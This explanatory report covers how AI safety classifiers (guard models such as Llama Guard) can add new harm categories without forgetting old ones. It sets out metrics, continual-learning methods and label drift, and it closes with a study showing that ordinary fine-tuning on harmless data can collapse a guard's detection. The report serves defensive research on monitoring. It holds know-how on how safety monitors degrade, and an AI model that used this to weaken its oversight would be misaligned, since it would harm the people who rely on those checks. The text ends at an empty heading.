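# Can safety classifiers learn newly defined harms without forgetting old ones?

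## What a guard model does and what changes when a harm is added

A guard model is a classifier that labels each prompt to an AI system, and each response from it, as safe or unsafe. The product using the guard model can then block the unsafe ones. Many guard models are small language models. Their developers train them on examples sorted into a fixed list of harm categories, such as self-harm or hate, and write a policy that defines each category and its boundaries.

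A guard model's list of harm categories rarely stays complete for long. Products gain tools that attackers can abuse, and moderators find misuse that the list does not cover. A developer who adds a category after release wants the guard to detect the new harm without getting worse at detecting the old ones. But training on new examples changes the weights learned in earlier training, so performance on the old categories can fall, sometimes steeply. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Harms that fit no category are also a problem, because developers cannot collect examples of harms they have not thought of.

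### From a conversation to a verdict

Meta's Llama Guard models work in the usual way. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the full prompt for Llama Guard 4, the 2025 version. The prompt opens with a task description, followed by the harm categories, the conversation and an instruction to assess only the last message. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if the message is unsafe, lists the codes of the violated categories on the second, such as S9 for indiscriminate weapons. Developers leave the reply out of the prompt when checking a user's message, but include both when checking a reply, since the question provides context.

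A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each candidate. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the probability at the first token of the guard model's output serves as the "unsafe" score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a message counts as unsafe. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

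Suppose a test set holds 1,000 conversations, 100 harmful and 900 harmless, and the guard flags 125 of them: 80 harmful and 45 harmless.

- Recall, the share of harmful items caught, is 80/100 = 0.80.
- The false positive rate, the share of harmless items wrongly flagged, is 45/900 = 0.05.
- Precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful, is 80/125 = 0.64.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) = 0.71.

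Some benchmarks, including *TRACE* (2026), also report the false negative rate, which is one minus recall, or 0.20 here. F1 depends on the proportion of harmful conversations in the test set as well as on the guard. With 500 harmful and 500 harmless conversations, the same recall and false positive rate would give an F1 of 0.86, so F1 scores from different test sets are hard to compare.

### The verdict and the category can fail separately

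None of those four numbers depends on which category the guard names. If a guard blocks a request for help with a scam but labels it as privacy, the verdict still counts as correct. Meta scored Llama Guard 2 this way. In the model card reproduced in Hugging Face's *Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B-GGUF*, the miss rate for each category counts only harmful items that the guard called safe, so a harmful item flagged under the wrong category is not a miss.

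Guard models make many errors on tests that do score the category they name. The guard in *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), which handles images as well as text, named the right category in 2,990 of 3,900 harmful examples, or 76.7%. Its most common errors were between similar categories, with unfair content labelled as toxic content and fraud labelled as a violation of personal property. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an existing guard model, Qwen3Guard-8B, by training it further on a smaller, specific dataset. They measured both its verdicts and its category labels on one benchmark. The model reached an F1 of 91% on the verdict and an average F1 of 71% across the 15 categories. Part of that gap exists because naming categories is a harder task, since 35% of the unsafe conversations belonged to several categories at once.

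Developers disagree about how much it matters for a guard to name the category of harm. *PL-Guard* (2025), a Polish benchmark, treats the safe-or-unsafe decision as the main aim in deployment. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) argues that production systems need the category because they usually have to tell the user why they blocked a request. One NVIDIA guard, described in *Nemotron Content Safety*, has a policy with 22 categories but outputs only "harmful" or "unharmful". *GLiGuard* (2026) predicts the verdict and the category separately, then combines them with fixed rules. A detected category can turn a "safe" verdict into "unsafe" but never the reverse, so wrongly detecting a category can cause the guard to block safe content.

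When a developer adds a harm, the guard model may already be blocking much of it under a related category. An update can also make the model mix up its category labels without changing its verdicts on whether content is safe.

### How the Llama Guard list grew

| Version | Released | Categories | Main change to the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | December 2023 | 6 | Original list |
| Llama Guard 2 | April 2024 | 11 | Privacy, intellectual property and specialized advice come in; several old categories split or merge |
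| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | July 2024 | 14 | Defamation, elections and code interpreter abuse |
| Llama Guard 4 | April 2025 | 14 | None; coverage of images |

Meta reorganized Llama Guard's categories as it added new ones. The first version's page in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists a single category for violence and hate and another for controlled substances. Llama Guard 2 followed a hazard list from the industry consortium MLCommons that separates violent crimes from hate and puts drug offences under non-violent crimes. Meta initially left out two of the 13 MLCommons hazards, elections and defamation, on the ground that judging them requires up-to-date facts. It added them in Llama Guard 3 with a warning that this difficulty remained. Some category codes also changed meaning between versions. S5 meant specialized advice in Llama Guard 2 and defamation in Llama Guard 3, so a company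 that kept logs by code would have had to translate them.

An older guard model performs poorly when the list of harms grows. Meta ran the original Llama Guard, unchanged, on the test set it had built for 11 categories. The model scored an F1 of 0.665, compared with 0.915 for Llama Guard 2, according to Hugging Face's copy of the model card. The original had a lower false positive rate (0.027 compared with 0.040), so its low F1 came from missed harms. Meta attributed the low score to the expansion of the list.

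### New categories, moved boundaries and unfamiliar forms

Code interpreter abuse, which covers attacks on the tools that let a language model run code, was an entirely new category that Llama Guard 2 had not been trained on. On Meta's test, Llama Guard 2 scored a seemingly passable F1 of 0.683, but its false positive rate was 0.670, meaning it flagged two thirds of the harmless cases. Llama Guard 3, which was trained on examples of the category, scored an F1 of 0.885 and had a false positive rate of 0.125.

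A developer can also keep a category and move its boundary. BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, counts more content as unsafe than Meta's policy does. When Meta fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on BeaverTails, F1 on the dataset's test set rose from 0.736 to 0.852 and the false positive rate rose from 0.059 to 0.101, according to the Hugging Face model card. Meta didn't report how the retrained model scored on Meta's own policy. Those scores would have been hard to interpret, because moving a boundary makes some old labels wrong under the new rule. A lower score on the old test may mean that the update worked.

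Sometimes the policy stays the same, but the harm appears in a form the guard has rarely been trained on. Using the same list of hazards for both languages, Llama Guard 2 had an F1 score of 0.911 on French conversations and 0.681 on Italian ones. After Meta added multilingual training data, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.943 on French and 0.873 on Italian. Images raise the same issue, and Meta's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision* applies the 13 MLCommons categories to images that accompany text. These changes are easy to overlook because a review of the policy would find nothing missing.

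### What the developer knows about a harm

How well a guard can handle a harm depends on what its developer had at training time. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, a survey of classifiers that must also reject inputs from no known class, supply a useful vocabulary. "Known known" classes have labelled training examples. "Unknown known" classes have a description but no examples. "Unknown unknown" classes have neither. (The survey's remaining group, "known unknowns", consists of labelled examples from outside the classes of interest; harmless conversations play roughly that part in a guard's training data.)

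For a guard model, the first group contains the harms it was trained on, such as violent crimes in every Llama Guard. The second contains harms that someone has defined but the guard was not trained on. In 2024, for example, MLCommons had defined categories for elections and defamation that Llama Guard 2 did not cover. A developer can still write such a definition into the prompt of a policy-conditioned guard, which is meant to apply whatever categories the prompt contains. An unknown unknown is a harm that no category describes and nobody has yet thought to look for, so the developer has no definition to write.

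Harms missing from a taxonomy can be defined later. Ghosh and colleagues gave their annotators 12 core categories and an "Other" option, and asked anyone who chose "Other" to pick from some candidate hazards or describe the hazard in free text. The team later sorted the descriptions into nine further categories, including malware and manipulation. This procedure depends on a person recognising the content as harmful, so a harm that every annotator thought innocent would have stayed unknown.

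### Measuring what an update destroys

The standard measure of forgetting comes from Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*. For each earlier category, take the best score the model ever had on it and subtract the score it has now. Then average over the earlier categories. If $a_{l,j}$ is the score on category $j$ after training stage $l$, and each stage adds one category, forgetting after stage $k$ is

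$$F_k = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\left(\max_{l<k} a_{l,j} - a_{k,j}\right)$$

Consider an invented guard that learns self-harm, then weapons, then gambling facilitation. The table gives its recall on each category after each stage.

| After training on | Self-harm | Weapons | Gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.86 | | |
| Weapons | 0.90 | 0.88 | |
| Gambling | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

The score for self-harm has fallen by 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 and the score for weapons by 0.88 − 0.82 = 0.06, so forgetting, the average of the two, is 0.13. The average excludes gambling because it is the newest category. The formula measures each fall from the best earlier score because the first score may not be the highest. Here, training on weapons improved detection of self-harm, so a comparison with the original 0.86 would miss part of the later fall.

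Chaudhry and colleagues also measure intransigence, a model's failure to learn the new task. It is the score of a reference model trained on all the data, minus the score of the updated model. If a guard trained on all three harms together scored 0.95 on gambling, the invented guard's score of 0.91 would give it an intransigence of 0.04. Reducing forgetting usually increases intransigence, because tight constraints on the old weights protect the old categories but make the new one harder to learn.

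Their formula for forgetting uses accuracy. This report uses recall instead, so it also has to give the false positive rate, because a guard that flagged every message would have perfect recall and show no forgetting.

### What an overall score can hide

Rare categories barely affect a pooled score. Mo and colleagues' benchmark contains 10,647 harmful conversations that belong to exactly one category, and only 70 of them concern child abuse. A hypothetical guard that catches 9,582 of the 10,647, including 63 of the 70, and wrongly flags 500 harmless conversations would have an F1 of 0.925. If an update made it miss every child abuse case but catch 106 more of the others, with the same number of false alarms, its F1 would rise to 0.927.

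Macro F1 helps reveal a failure in a single category, because it averages the categories' F1 scores with equal weight. With 15 categories, a fall from 0.90 to zero in one of them lowers the average by 0.06. That drop is large enough to notice unless gains in other categories offset it, but it doesn't show which category failed.

A guard model's accuracy can vary widely between harm categories even without an update. Llama Guard 2, with an overall F1 of 0.915, missed 4% of violent crime cases and 28% of self-harm cases in Meta's own test. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.556 for Llama Guard 3 8B across seven categories, with scores ranging from 0.775 to 0.384. Much smaller models did poorly on the same categories, and the paper takes this as a sign that the category definitions are more at fault than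 model size. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), guards averaged 0.715 on hate speech under Instagram's rules and 0.273 on identity misrepresentation. Establishing whether an update made a guard worse therefore requires scores for each category before and after the update.

### Ways of updating a guard

The update that takes the least computation is fine-tuning the existing guard on examples of the new harm alone. A common way to reduce the computation further is LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. *LoRA* (2021) reports that this cut the number of trainable parameters 10,000-fold for GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. The added matrices can still change the guard's output for old harms, even though the original weights are frozen.

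Replay mixes stored or synthesized examples of the old categories into the new training data. The set of old examples can be small; Chaudhry and colleagues kept at most 5% of the earlier data. Joint retraining trains the starting model again on all the old and new data. It takes the most compute and requires the developer to have kept all the old data.

Meta's releases come close to joint retraining, although each also moved to a newer base model. Meta trained Llama Guard 3 on the English data from the first Llama Guard, plus new data for the added categories. For Llama Guard 4, it added more examples to the Llama Guard 3 data. Outsiders cannot tell whether performance on any old category got worse, because the Llama Guard 3 card compares versions by language and by tool, and NVIDIA's page for Llama Guard 4 gives only averages over 13 categories.

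## Learning classes in stages: the experiments behind the main methods

Researchers studied how to add classes to a neural network long before guard models existed, mostly with small networks and pictures. In their standard experiment, they split the classes of a dataset into groups and train a network in stages, using examples from only one group at each stage. After the last stage, they test it on every class. Split MNIST, a popular version, divides the ten handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset into five pairs. Split CIFAR-100, which is harder, uses small colour photographs of 100 kinds of object, divided into ten groups of ten.

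### What changes when the network does not know the stage

*Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) compared twelve methods on these datasets under three sets of conditions. For example, the first stage might cover the digits 0 and 1, the second 2 and 3, and so on.

- In task-incremental learning, the network receives the stage along with the image. For an image from the second stage, it only has to decide between 2 and 3.
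- In domain-incremental learning, the network does not receive the stage, but every stage asks the same question, such as whether the digit is even or odd.
- In class-incremental learning, the network does not receive the stage and has to pick one of all ten digits.

The table gives the main methods' percent accuracy after the last stage. A dash means the researchers did not test the method under that condition.

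| Method | Digits, stage given | Digits, same question | Digits, all 10 classes | Photos, stage given | Photos, all 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training in stages, no protection | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 | 61.4 | 7.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 | 76.3 | 8.2 |
| Learning without forgetting | 99.6 | 71.2 | 21.9 | 78.6 | 25.6 |
| Replay of stored examples | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 | 76.4 | 37.6 |
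| iCaRL | – | – | 92.5 | – | 37.8 |
| Separate network per stage | 99.6 | – | – | 76.8 | – |
| Generative model per class | – | – | 93.8 | – | 46.8 |
| Joint training on everything | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 78.8 | 49.8 |

Without protection against forgetting, the network scores 19.9% on all ten digits, about what it would score if it recognised the last two digits it learned and mistook every other digit for one of them.

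A guard model that names harm categories faces the class-incremental problem, because it isn't told which update covered a message's topic. A guard that only outputs "safe" or "unsafe" is closer to the domain-incremental case, since the two answers stay the same while the content changes. Leaving out the category names makes the problem easier but does not remove it, as the unprotected network reached only 60.1% with two possible answers, where guessing gives 50%.

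### Penalties on changing important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) protects old classes by making important weights costly to change. After each stage, the method stores the value of every weight and estimates how important that weight was. To do so, it measures how strongly a small change in the weight would alter the log probability of each class. It squares that number and averages it over the training examples, counting likely classes more heavily. In the next stage, training minimizes

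$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{k}\sum_i F_i^{(k)}\left(\theta_i - \hat\theta_i^{(k)}\right)^2$$

Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the ordinary classification loss on the new data, $\hat\theta_i^{(k)}$ is the value of weight $i$ at the end of earlier stage $k$, and $F_i^{(k)}$ is its importance for that stage. The developer sets $\lambda$, the overall strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, moving a weight of importance 10 by 0.2 adds 0.2 to the loss. The same move adds only 0.002 if the weight's importance is 0.1. The network therefore learns new classes mainly by changing weights that mattered little before.

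EWC almost matches joint training on digits when the network is told which stage a digit comes from, but it barely improves on training with no protection against forgetting when the network has to choose among all ten digits. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that this is because a network can learn to tell 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and keep both abilities without ever having compared a 1 with a 2. Penalties on weights preserve what the network learned earlier, but they don't teach it to tell apart digits from different stages.

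### Distillation from the old model

Learning without forgetting (LwF) constrains the network's outputs instead of its weights. Before a new stage begins, the developer saves a frozen copy of the model. During training, both models process each new example. The new model has to match the example's true label and also reproduce the probabilities that the old model assigns to the old classes. Training a model to match another model's outputs is called distillation. The loss for an example $x$ is

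$$L = L_{\text{new}} - \sum_{o\,\in\,\text{old classes}} q_{\text{old}}(o\mid x)\,\log q_{\text{new}}(o\mid x)$$

where $q_{\text{old}}$ and $q_{\text{new}}$ are the two models' probabilities after softening. Softening raises the small probabilities, so the new model also learns which old classes the old model considered second or third best.

LwF needs no old data, so a developer who has deleted earlier training conversations could still use it. But its only information about the old classes comes from the old model's outputs on new examples, and a picture of a 2 may reveal little about how a 0 differs from a 1. LwF scored 21.9% on all ten digits. A related method, FROMP, also limits changes in the network's outputs, but it does this using 100 stored examples of each old class. It scored 77.4%.

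### Replay and iCaRL

The simplest form of replay that van de Ven and colleagues tested stored 100 random examples of each class and included as many old examples as new ones in every training batch. The old examples' weight in the loss grew with each stage, reaching 80% by the fifth. Replay raised accuracy on all ten digits to 88.8%, even though 100 examples is less than 2% of the training images for a digit. On the photographs, where 100 examples is a fifth of each class, accuracy was still 12 percentage points below joint training.

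iCaRL combines replay with distillation and a different way of classifying:

1. The network trains on the new data and the stored examples together. For new classes the targets are the true labels, and for old classes they are the old model's outputs.
2. The method picks examples of each new class to store. It converts every image into features (the numbers in the network's last hidden layer) and finds the class average. It then adds images one at a time, each time choosing the one that brings the average of the stored set closest to the class average.
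3. To classify a new image, the method computes the average features of the stored examples for each class and picks the class with the nearest average.

iCaRL recomputes these averages with the current network, so they change along with the features. iCaRL clearly beat simple replay only when the memory was small. More complicated ways of using stored examples often did worse. A-GEM, which lets the network learn from new data only if the loss on old examples does not rise, scored 65.1% on all ten digits.

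A developer who can't keep old examples might generate replacements. In the same study, replaying generated images worked well for digits (90.4%) but failed for photographs (9.7%, compared with 7.7% for no protection). This shows that replay depends on the quality of the replayed examples. The generator was a small network trained in stages alongside the classifier, so the result is weak evidence about how well replaying text written by a modern language model would work.

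### New parameters for each stage

Another option is to leave the old weights alone and add new ones. If each stage trains its own network, later training can't overwrite the earlier networks, so nothing is forgotten. On photographs, separate networks did better than EWC and replay when the stage each input came from was given, even though each network was only a fraction of the size. Without that information, it is hard to know which network to use for a new input. A guard such as RouteGuard, which has frozen experts for different families of harm, needs a way to make that choice.

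A generative classifier trains a small generative model for each class, using only that class's examples. It assigns an image to the class whose model gives it the highest likelihood, so it does not have to choose a stage. It was the most accurate staged method across all 100 kinds of object, at 46.8% compared with 49.8% for joint training. Adding a class does not alter the other classes' models, but classifying an image requires running every model.

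Methods that add parameters can also produce large networks. *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) reports that DER, which expands its network after every stage, can reach 117.6 million parameters after 20 stages on CIFAR-100. Two methods that fit every stage into one network of fixed size needed 44.6 million and 11.6 million.

### GDumb: retraining on a small memory

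*GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020) proposed a deliberately crude baseline. The method stores up to a fixed number of examples and keeps the classes balanced. When a new class arrives and the memory is full, it deletes random examples from the largest class to make room. When someone needs a prediction, it trains a network from scratch on only the stored examples. It does not penalize changes to weights, use distillation or keep an old model.

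GDumb nevertheless had the highest accuracy in almost all of Prabhu and colleagues' experiments, often by a large margin, even though they compared it with other methods in the settings those methods were designed for. A method that also learns from the full stream of data should beat one that throws most of it away, so this result is a problem for the more complex methods. *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024), which Prabhu wrote with other colleagues, sums up GDumb's central claim as that a baseline using only the latest memory can recover the whole performance of continual learning methods. The later paper's own claim is that random features computed from raw pixels beat the features that networks learn from a stream of images.

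A small memory is not always enough. In GDumb's supplementary material, Prabhu and colleagues report tests with improved network designs. Training on 250 stored digits (25 per class) gave about 97% accuracy, while training on 2,000 photographs from CIFAR-100 (20 per class) gave about 28%. Harm categories probably resemble the photographs more than the digits, since requests for help with fraud vary far more than drawings of a 7.

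GDumb suggests a useful test for guard models, which is to compare any special updating method with retraining the starting model on the new examples plus whatever old ones are available. If all the old data are available, this baseline becomes joint retraining, which Sangfor uses for its production guard. However, *FETCH* (2024), which builds on GDumb, points out that licences and privacy rules can prevent developers from storing raw data, and users' conversations with an AI system are often private.

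### Classifying within a stage and identifying the stage

The gap between the columns of the table suggests that a class-incremental model has two jobs. Kim and colleagues made this precise. If each input belongs to exactly one class and each class to exactly one stage, then

$$P(\text{class } j \text{ of stage } k \mid x) = P(\text{class } j \mid x, \text{stage } k)\times P(\text{stage } k \mid x)$$

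Suppose a guard learns self-harm and weapons in its first stage, then gambling and scams in its second. A user asks for help running an illegal betting site. Among the second-stage categories, the guard gives gambling a probability of 0.95. Among the first-stage categories, it gives weapons 0.6. If it gives the first stage a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.3, then weapons gets 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and gambling gets 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285. The guard wrongly picks weapons, even though it classifies the request almost perfectly within the second stage.

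The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right answer. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the model's total loss is at most the loss within the stage plus the loss from identifying the stage. Kim and colleagues also proved the converse, that a model with a low total loss must contain a good solution to each part.

They then connected the second part to out-of-distribution detection. If each stage has a detector that estimates the probability that an input belongs to one of that stage's classes, dividing each detector's output by the sum of all the outputs gives a probability for each stage. These probabilities identify the stage well if the detectors are accurate. Conversely, a model that identifies the stage well can serve as a detector for each stage. Regularization methods such as EWC don't train this ability, but replay does, because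 the network also trains on old examples, which lie outside the current stage.

Their experiments support the theory. HAT, a method that protects the weights important to each stage, classified 84.0% of CIFAR-100 photographs correctly when given the stage in which each photograph's class was taught, and 41.1% without it. Without the stage, it therefore failed on about half of the photographs it could otherwise classify. When Kim and colleagues trained each stage with CSI, a stronger detection method, the figures rose to 92.0% and 63.3%, and that share fell to under a third. Had the share stayed the same, better classification within stages would have raised overall accuracy only to about 45%, so most of the improvement came from identifying the stage more accurately.

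With CSI, HAT outperformed every replay method in the comparison without storing any examples. The best replay method on this test, DER++, stored 2,000 photographs and scored 53.7%. But CSI uses heavy data augmentation and combines several outputs for each image, so the methods did not train under equal conditions.

Classification accuracy did not always rise and fall with detection quality. Kim and colleagues scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random input from its own stage above a random input from another stage. When they adjusted LwF's outputs with another detection method, its AUC fell from 88.3% to 87.1%, but its accuracy rose from 45.3% to 51.8% because the adjustment reduced LwF's strong bias towards recent classes. AUC misses this bias because it is calculated separately for each detector, whereas a classifier has to compare scores from different stages.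 Using a small memory of old examples to help put these scores on a common scale raised the accuracy of HAT with CSI from 63.3% to 65.2%.

*Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* (2023) accepts the decomposition but argues that ordinary detectors are a poor choice for the second part. These detectors have to separate a stage's classes from every other possible input, so they don't use the information the system has about its other stages.

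### Where the assumptions fail for guards

The equation requires classes that do not overlap, but harm categories often do, as in Mo and colleagues' benchmark. A scam that exploits stolen medical records might belong to a fraud category from one stage and a privacy category from another. Because the stage probabilities must add up to one, they cannot both be high. A guard could instead make a separate yes-or-no decision for each category, but the equation would no longer apply.

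The theory also assumes that every input belongs to some stage. Prabhu and colleagues found the same assumption in all the work they reviewed, where test examples always came from the training distribution. If a message describes a harm that no category covers, the two stage detectors might give it 0.02 and 0.01. Dividing by their sum gives 0.67 and 0.33, which makes the first stage look fairly likely. The low original scores were the only sign that the message was unfamiliar, so a guard that needs to detect unknown harms should keep them. Methods for detecting unknown inputs use such scores.

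A safety classifier has a "safe" class in every stage. Kim and colleagues allow a class to reappear in later stages and treat the new examples as extra training data for that class. This works when a class keeps the same meaning, as "dog" does, but the meaning of "safe" changes whenever the policy gains a category.

### Where language models forget

Unlike the networks in the digit experiments, most guard models start from a language model already trained on a large amount of text. In *Learn or Recall?*, Zheng, Qiu and Ma (2023) asked whether such models really lose what they know about old classes. They separated the backbone, which turns text into features, from the output layer, which uses those features to choose a class.

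In one experiment, the researchers trained language models in 15 stages to recognise what a user's request was about. Accuracy fell from about 98% to 10% over those stages. After each stage, the researchers also froze the backbone and trained a fresh output layer on data from all 15 stages. The accuracy of this "probe" measures how much useful information the features still contain. For Pythia-410m, a model with 410 million parameters, the probe scored 91.1% both before the first stage and after the last. The backbone's features still separated the classes, but the original output layer no longer used them correctly.

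The output layer compares a text's features with a list of weights for each class. Zheng and colleagues found that training on new classes pushed the old classes' weights away from the positions where they had worked. Their tests of possible remedies supported this. With an output layer that compares only the direction of the weights and features, Pythia-410m scored 6.0% after the last stage. Freezing the backbone left the score at 6.1%, while freezing the old classes' output weights raised it to 64.3%.

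The full method, SEQ*, trains the backbone briefly on the first stage and then freezes it. It also freezes each class's output weights once the model has learned that class. SEQ* scored 76.0% without storing any old examples, and 84.5% when the researchers reserved output weights for future classes. The best competing method in the comparison scored 47.1%. Reserving the weights requires knowing how many stages will come, and developers of guards rarely know this.

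Work on images also supports freezing a pretrained backbone. *Random Representations for Continual Learning*, a summary from the research group Precog, reports that training only a linear output layer on frozen pretrained features beat most methods that kept adjusting the model.

This approach may work less well in a guard. The probe needs data from every stage, so it shows that the information survives but not that a developer without the old data could use it. SEQ* also did less well when old and new classes overlapped. On a set of news and question topics in which "Sci/Tech" and "Computers & Internet" belonged to different stages, it scored 70.6% even with reserved weights, while an older method that generates replay examples reached 74.5%. New harms will often overlap with old ones in the same way, and the guard then has to move the old boundary, which SEQ* freezes. Many guards also write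 their verdicts as text. Their categories share output tokens, so a developer cannot simply freeze the weights for one category.

The probe is still useful for diagnosis. If a guard misses old harms after an update, its developer can freeze the backbone and train a new output layer on a sample of old and new data. If detection recovers, the update damaged the output layer, which takes little compute to repair. If it does not, the backbone's features no longer distinguish the old harms.

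Recent research has also studied harmful text that changes form. *Knowledge-guided Continual Learning for Behavioral Analytics Systems* (2025) covers hate speech and similar content that shifts as posters try to avoid detection. It adds outside knowledge to replay, and tests adding it when choosing which examples to store, when replaying them, or both. *ContiGuard* (2026) updates a toxicity detector as people find new ways to disguise toxic text. Because the disguised text still belongs to the toxic class, this problem resembles the domain-incremental setting in the table, where replay reached 93.8%.

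### When old "safe" examples contain the new harm

Replay and joint retraining are the most reliable methods in these experiments, but both assume that old labels stay correct. That assumption holds for digit classification, where a 3 in the first stage is still a 3 in the last. It can fail for a guard, because "safe" means that a text falls under none of the categories in the current policy. If the policy doesn't yet cover gambling facilitation, annotators will correctly label a request for help running an illegal casino as safe. Once the policy covers it, that label is wrong, and replaying the example trains the guard to let the new harm through.

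Image segmentation has a similar problem. A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, and pixels outside the listed classes are labeled "background". If annotators mark only people in the first stage and only cars in the second, people are labeled as background in the second stage, just as cars were in the first. Cermelli, Mancini and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling the Background for Incremental Learning in Semantic Segmentation*, showed that this makes forgetting worse, because the model is trained on the new labels to classify people as background. Distillation can also interfere with learning the new class, because it trains the new model to match the old one, which classifies cars as background.

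Their solution was to treat "background" as an uncertain label:

- If a pixel in the new data has the label "background", the loss accepts either background or any old class. It uses the sum of their probabilities.
- If the old model calls a pixel background, distillation accepts either background or any new class from the new model.
- The output weights of each new class start as a copy of the background weights, adjusted so that the background and the new classes share the old background probability equally.

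Cermelli and colleagues tested this on a dataset with 20 kinds of object. They scored each class by the area where the prediction and the truth overlap, divided by the total area they cover. In the more realistic version of the test, images could contain objects from future stages labelled "background". When the model learned 15 classes and then five more together, LwF scored 53.3%, the corrected method 69.0% and joint training 77.4%. When the five classes arrived one at a time, LwF scored 1.8% and the corrected method 29.7%. The first correction raised the score on the 15 old classes from 1.0% to 12.0%, and the second raised it to 34.8%. If guards behave similarly, developers should add several new harms in one update rather than one at a time.

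Segmentation researchers usually assume that the old images are gone, but a guard developer who still has the old conversations can correct their labels. Suppose the old data contain 10,000 conversations labelled "safe", of which 100 are requests for help with illegal gambling. The developer collects 50 new gambling requests and labels them "unsafe", but leaves the old labels unchanged. If the guard cannot tell the old gambling requests from the new ones, training will lead it to give all of them the same probability of being unsafe, which is one third, because 50 of the 150 requests are labelled "unsafe".

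| Update | Gambling examples labelled unsafe | Gambling examples labelled safe | Learned probability of "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint retraining with the old labels | 50 | 100 | 0.33 |
| Replay of a random tenth of the old data | 50 | 10 | 0.83 |
| Joint retraining after relabelling | 150 | 0 | 1.00 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the first guard would miss the new harm entirely. Joint retraining protects best against forgetting, but here it does worse than replay because it reuses every outdated label. Relabelling fixes the error and also triples the number of gambling examples.

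In practice, the guard may learn to tell the two sets apart. If the developer's staff wrote the 50 new requests and users wrote the 100 old ones, the guard could learn that requests in the staff's style are unsafe and those in the users' style are safe. It would then do well on a test set written by the same staff but fail after release.

To reduce the work of reading 10,000 conversations to find 100, a developer can train a rough gambling detector on the new examples, run it on the old "safe" data and ask people to check the conversations with the highest scores. The developer could also adapt Cermelli and colleagues' loss to count either "safe" or "gambling" as correct for any old example labelled "safe". Suppose the guard gives such an example a probability of 0.2 for safe, 0.7 for gambling and 0.1 for other harms. The ordinary loss is −ln 0.2 = 1.61, which pushes the guard strongly towards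 "safe". The adapted loss is only −ln(0.2 + 0.7) = 0.11. However, the guard can then no longer learn from the old data that a question about poker odds is harmless, so the developer would need new, checked examples of harmless conversations about gambling.

Old test sets need the same revision. The test set in the earlier example had 900 harmless conversations, and the guard flagged 45 of them, a false positive rate of 0.05. If 18 of the other 855 were gambling requests and the updated guard caught all of them, the measured rate would rise to 63/900 = 0.07, even though the guard had made no new mistakes.

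## Guard models that lost old detections after ordinary updates

A guard can get worse without any change to its policy. A hospital might fine-tune one on harmless clinical conversations to improve its handling of medical language. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) tested how fine-tuning on harmless data affects three released guards: IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0 (2 billion parameters), Meta's Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) and WildGuard, an open guard built on the language model Mistral-7B.

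### Three guards trained on harmless instructions

Hossain and colleagues trained each guard for three passes on 2,000 random examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with written answers. They used QLoRA, a version of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights to save memory. With 32 examples per step, each update took fewer than 200 steps.

They then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and sorted the outputs by keyword. Outputs that declined the request counted as refusals, those that supplied harmful content as compliance, and the rest as ambiguous. The last column of each group shows results for guards trained with a penalty meant to prevent the damage.

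| Guard | Refusals, original | Refusals, fine-tuned | Refusals, with penalty | Ambiguous, original | Ambiguous, fine-tuned | Ambiguous, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85% | 0% | 75% | 15% | 100% | 20% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5% | 15% | 25% | 90% | 75% | 65% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 20% | 65% | 90% | 80% |

Granite Guardian went from refusing 17 of the 20 prompts to refusing none, and WildGuard went from seven to one. Llama Guard 3 went from one to three, so by this measure it improved.

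Hossain and colleagues attribute the losses to changes in how the guards represent prompts. Each layer of a language model turns a prompt into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. In a working guard, harmful and harmless prompts produce vectors in different regions. The researchers hypothesize that guards, because they specialize in one task, store this distinction along a few directions, which makes it easy to destroy. They picked 32 directions that carry much of the variation in these vectors, including the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. In Granite Guardian, 77% of the movement caused by fine-tuning lay along those directions. The distance between the average harmful vector and the average harmless one fell from 12.19 to 0.00.

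Results from the other two guards support the hypothesis less well. In WildGuard, 65% of the movement lay along the chosen directions, yet the gap between the two groups, relative to their spread, rose slightly from 0.97 to 1.01 while refusals fell. Hossain and colleagues attribute this to damage in the later step that turns vectors into output. Zheng and colleagues similarly found that old classes survived in a model's features after its output layer had stopped using them correctly. Hossain and colleagues also inferred how concentrated each guard's safety information was from how badly the guard collapsed, so the three results can't test the hypothesis independently.

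Granite Guardian seems to have stopped working altogether, rather than forgotten some harms. A distance of zero means that harmful and harmless prompts had the same average vector, and Hossain and colleagues describe the fine-tuned model's outputs as incoherent. A training run that failed for a technical reason could produce the same result, and they report no repeated runs.

### Refusals and detections

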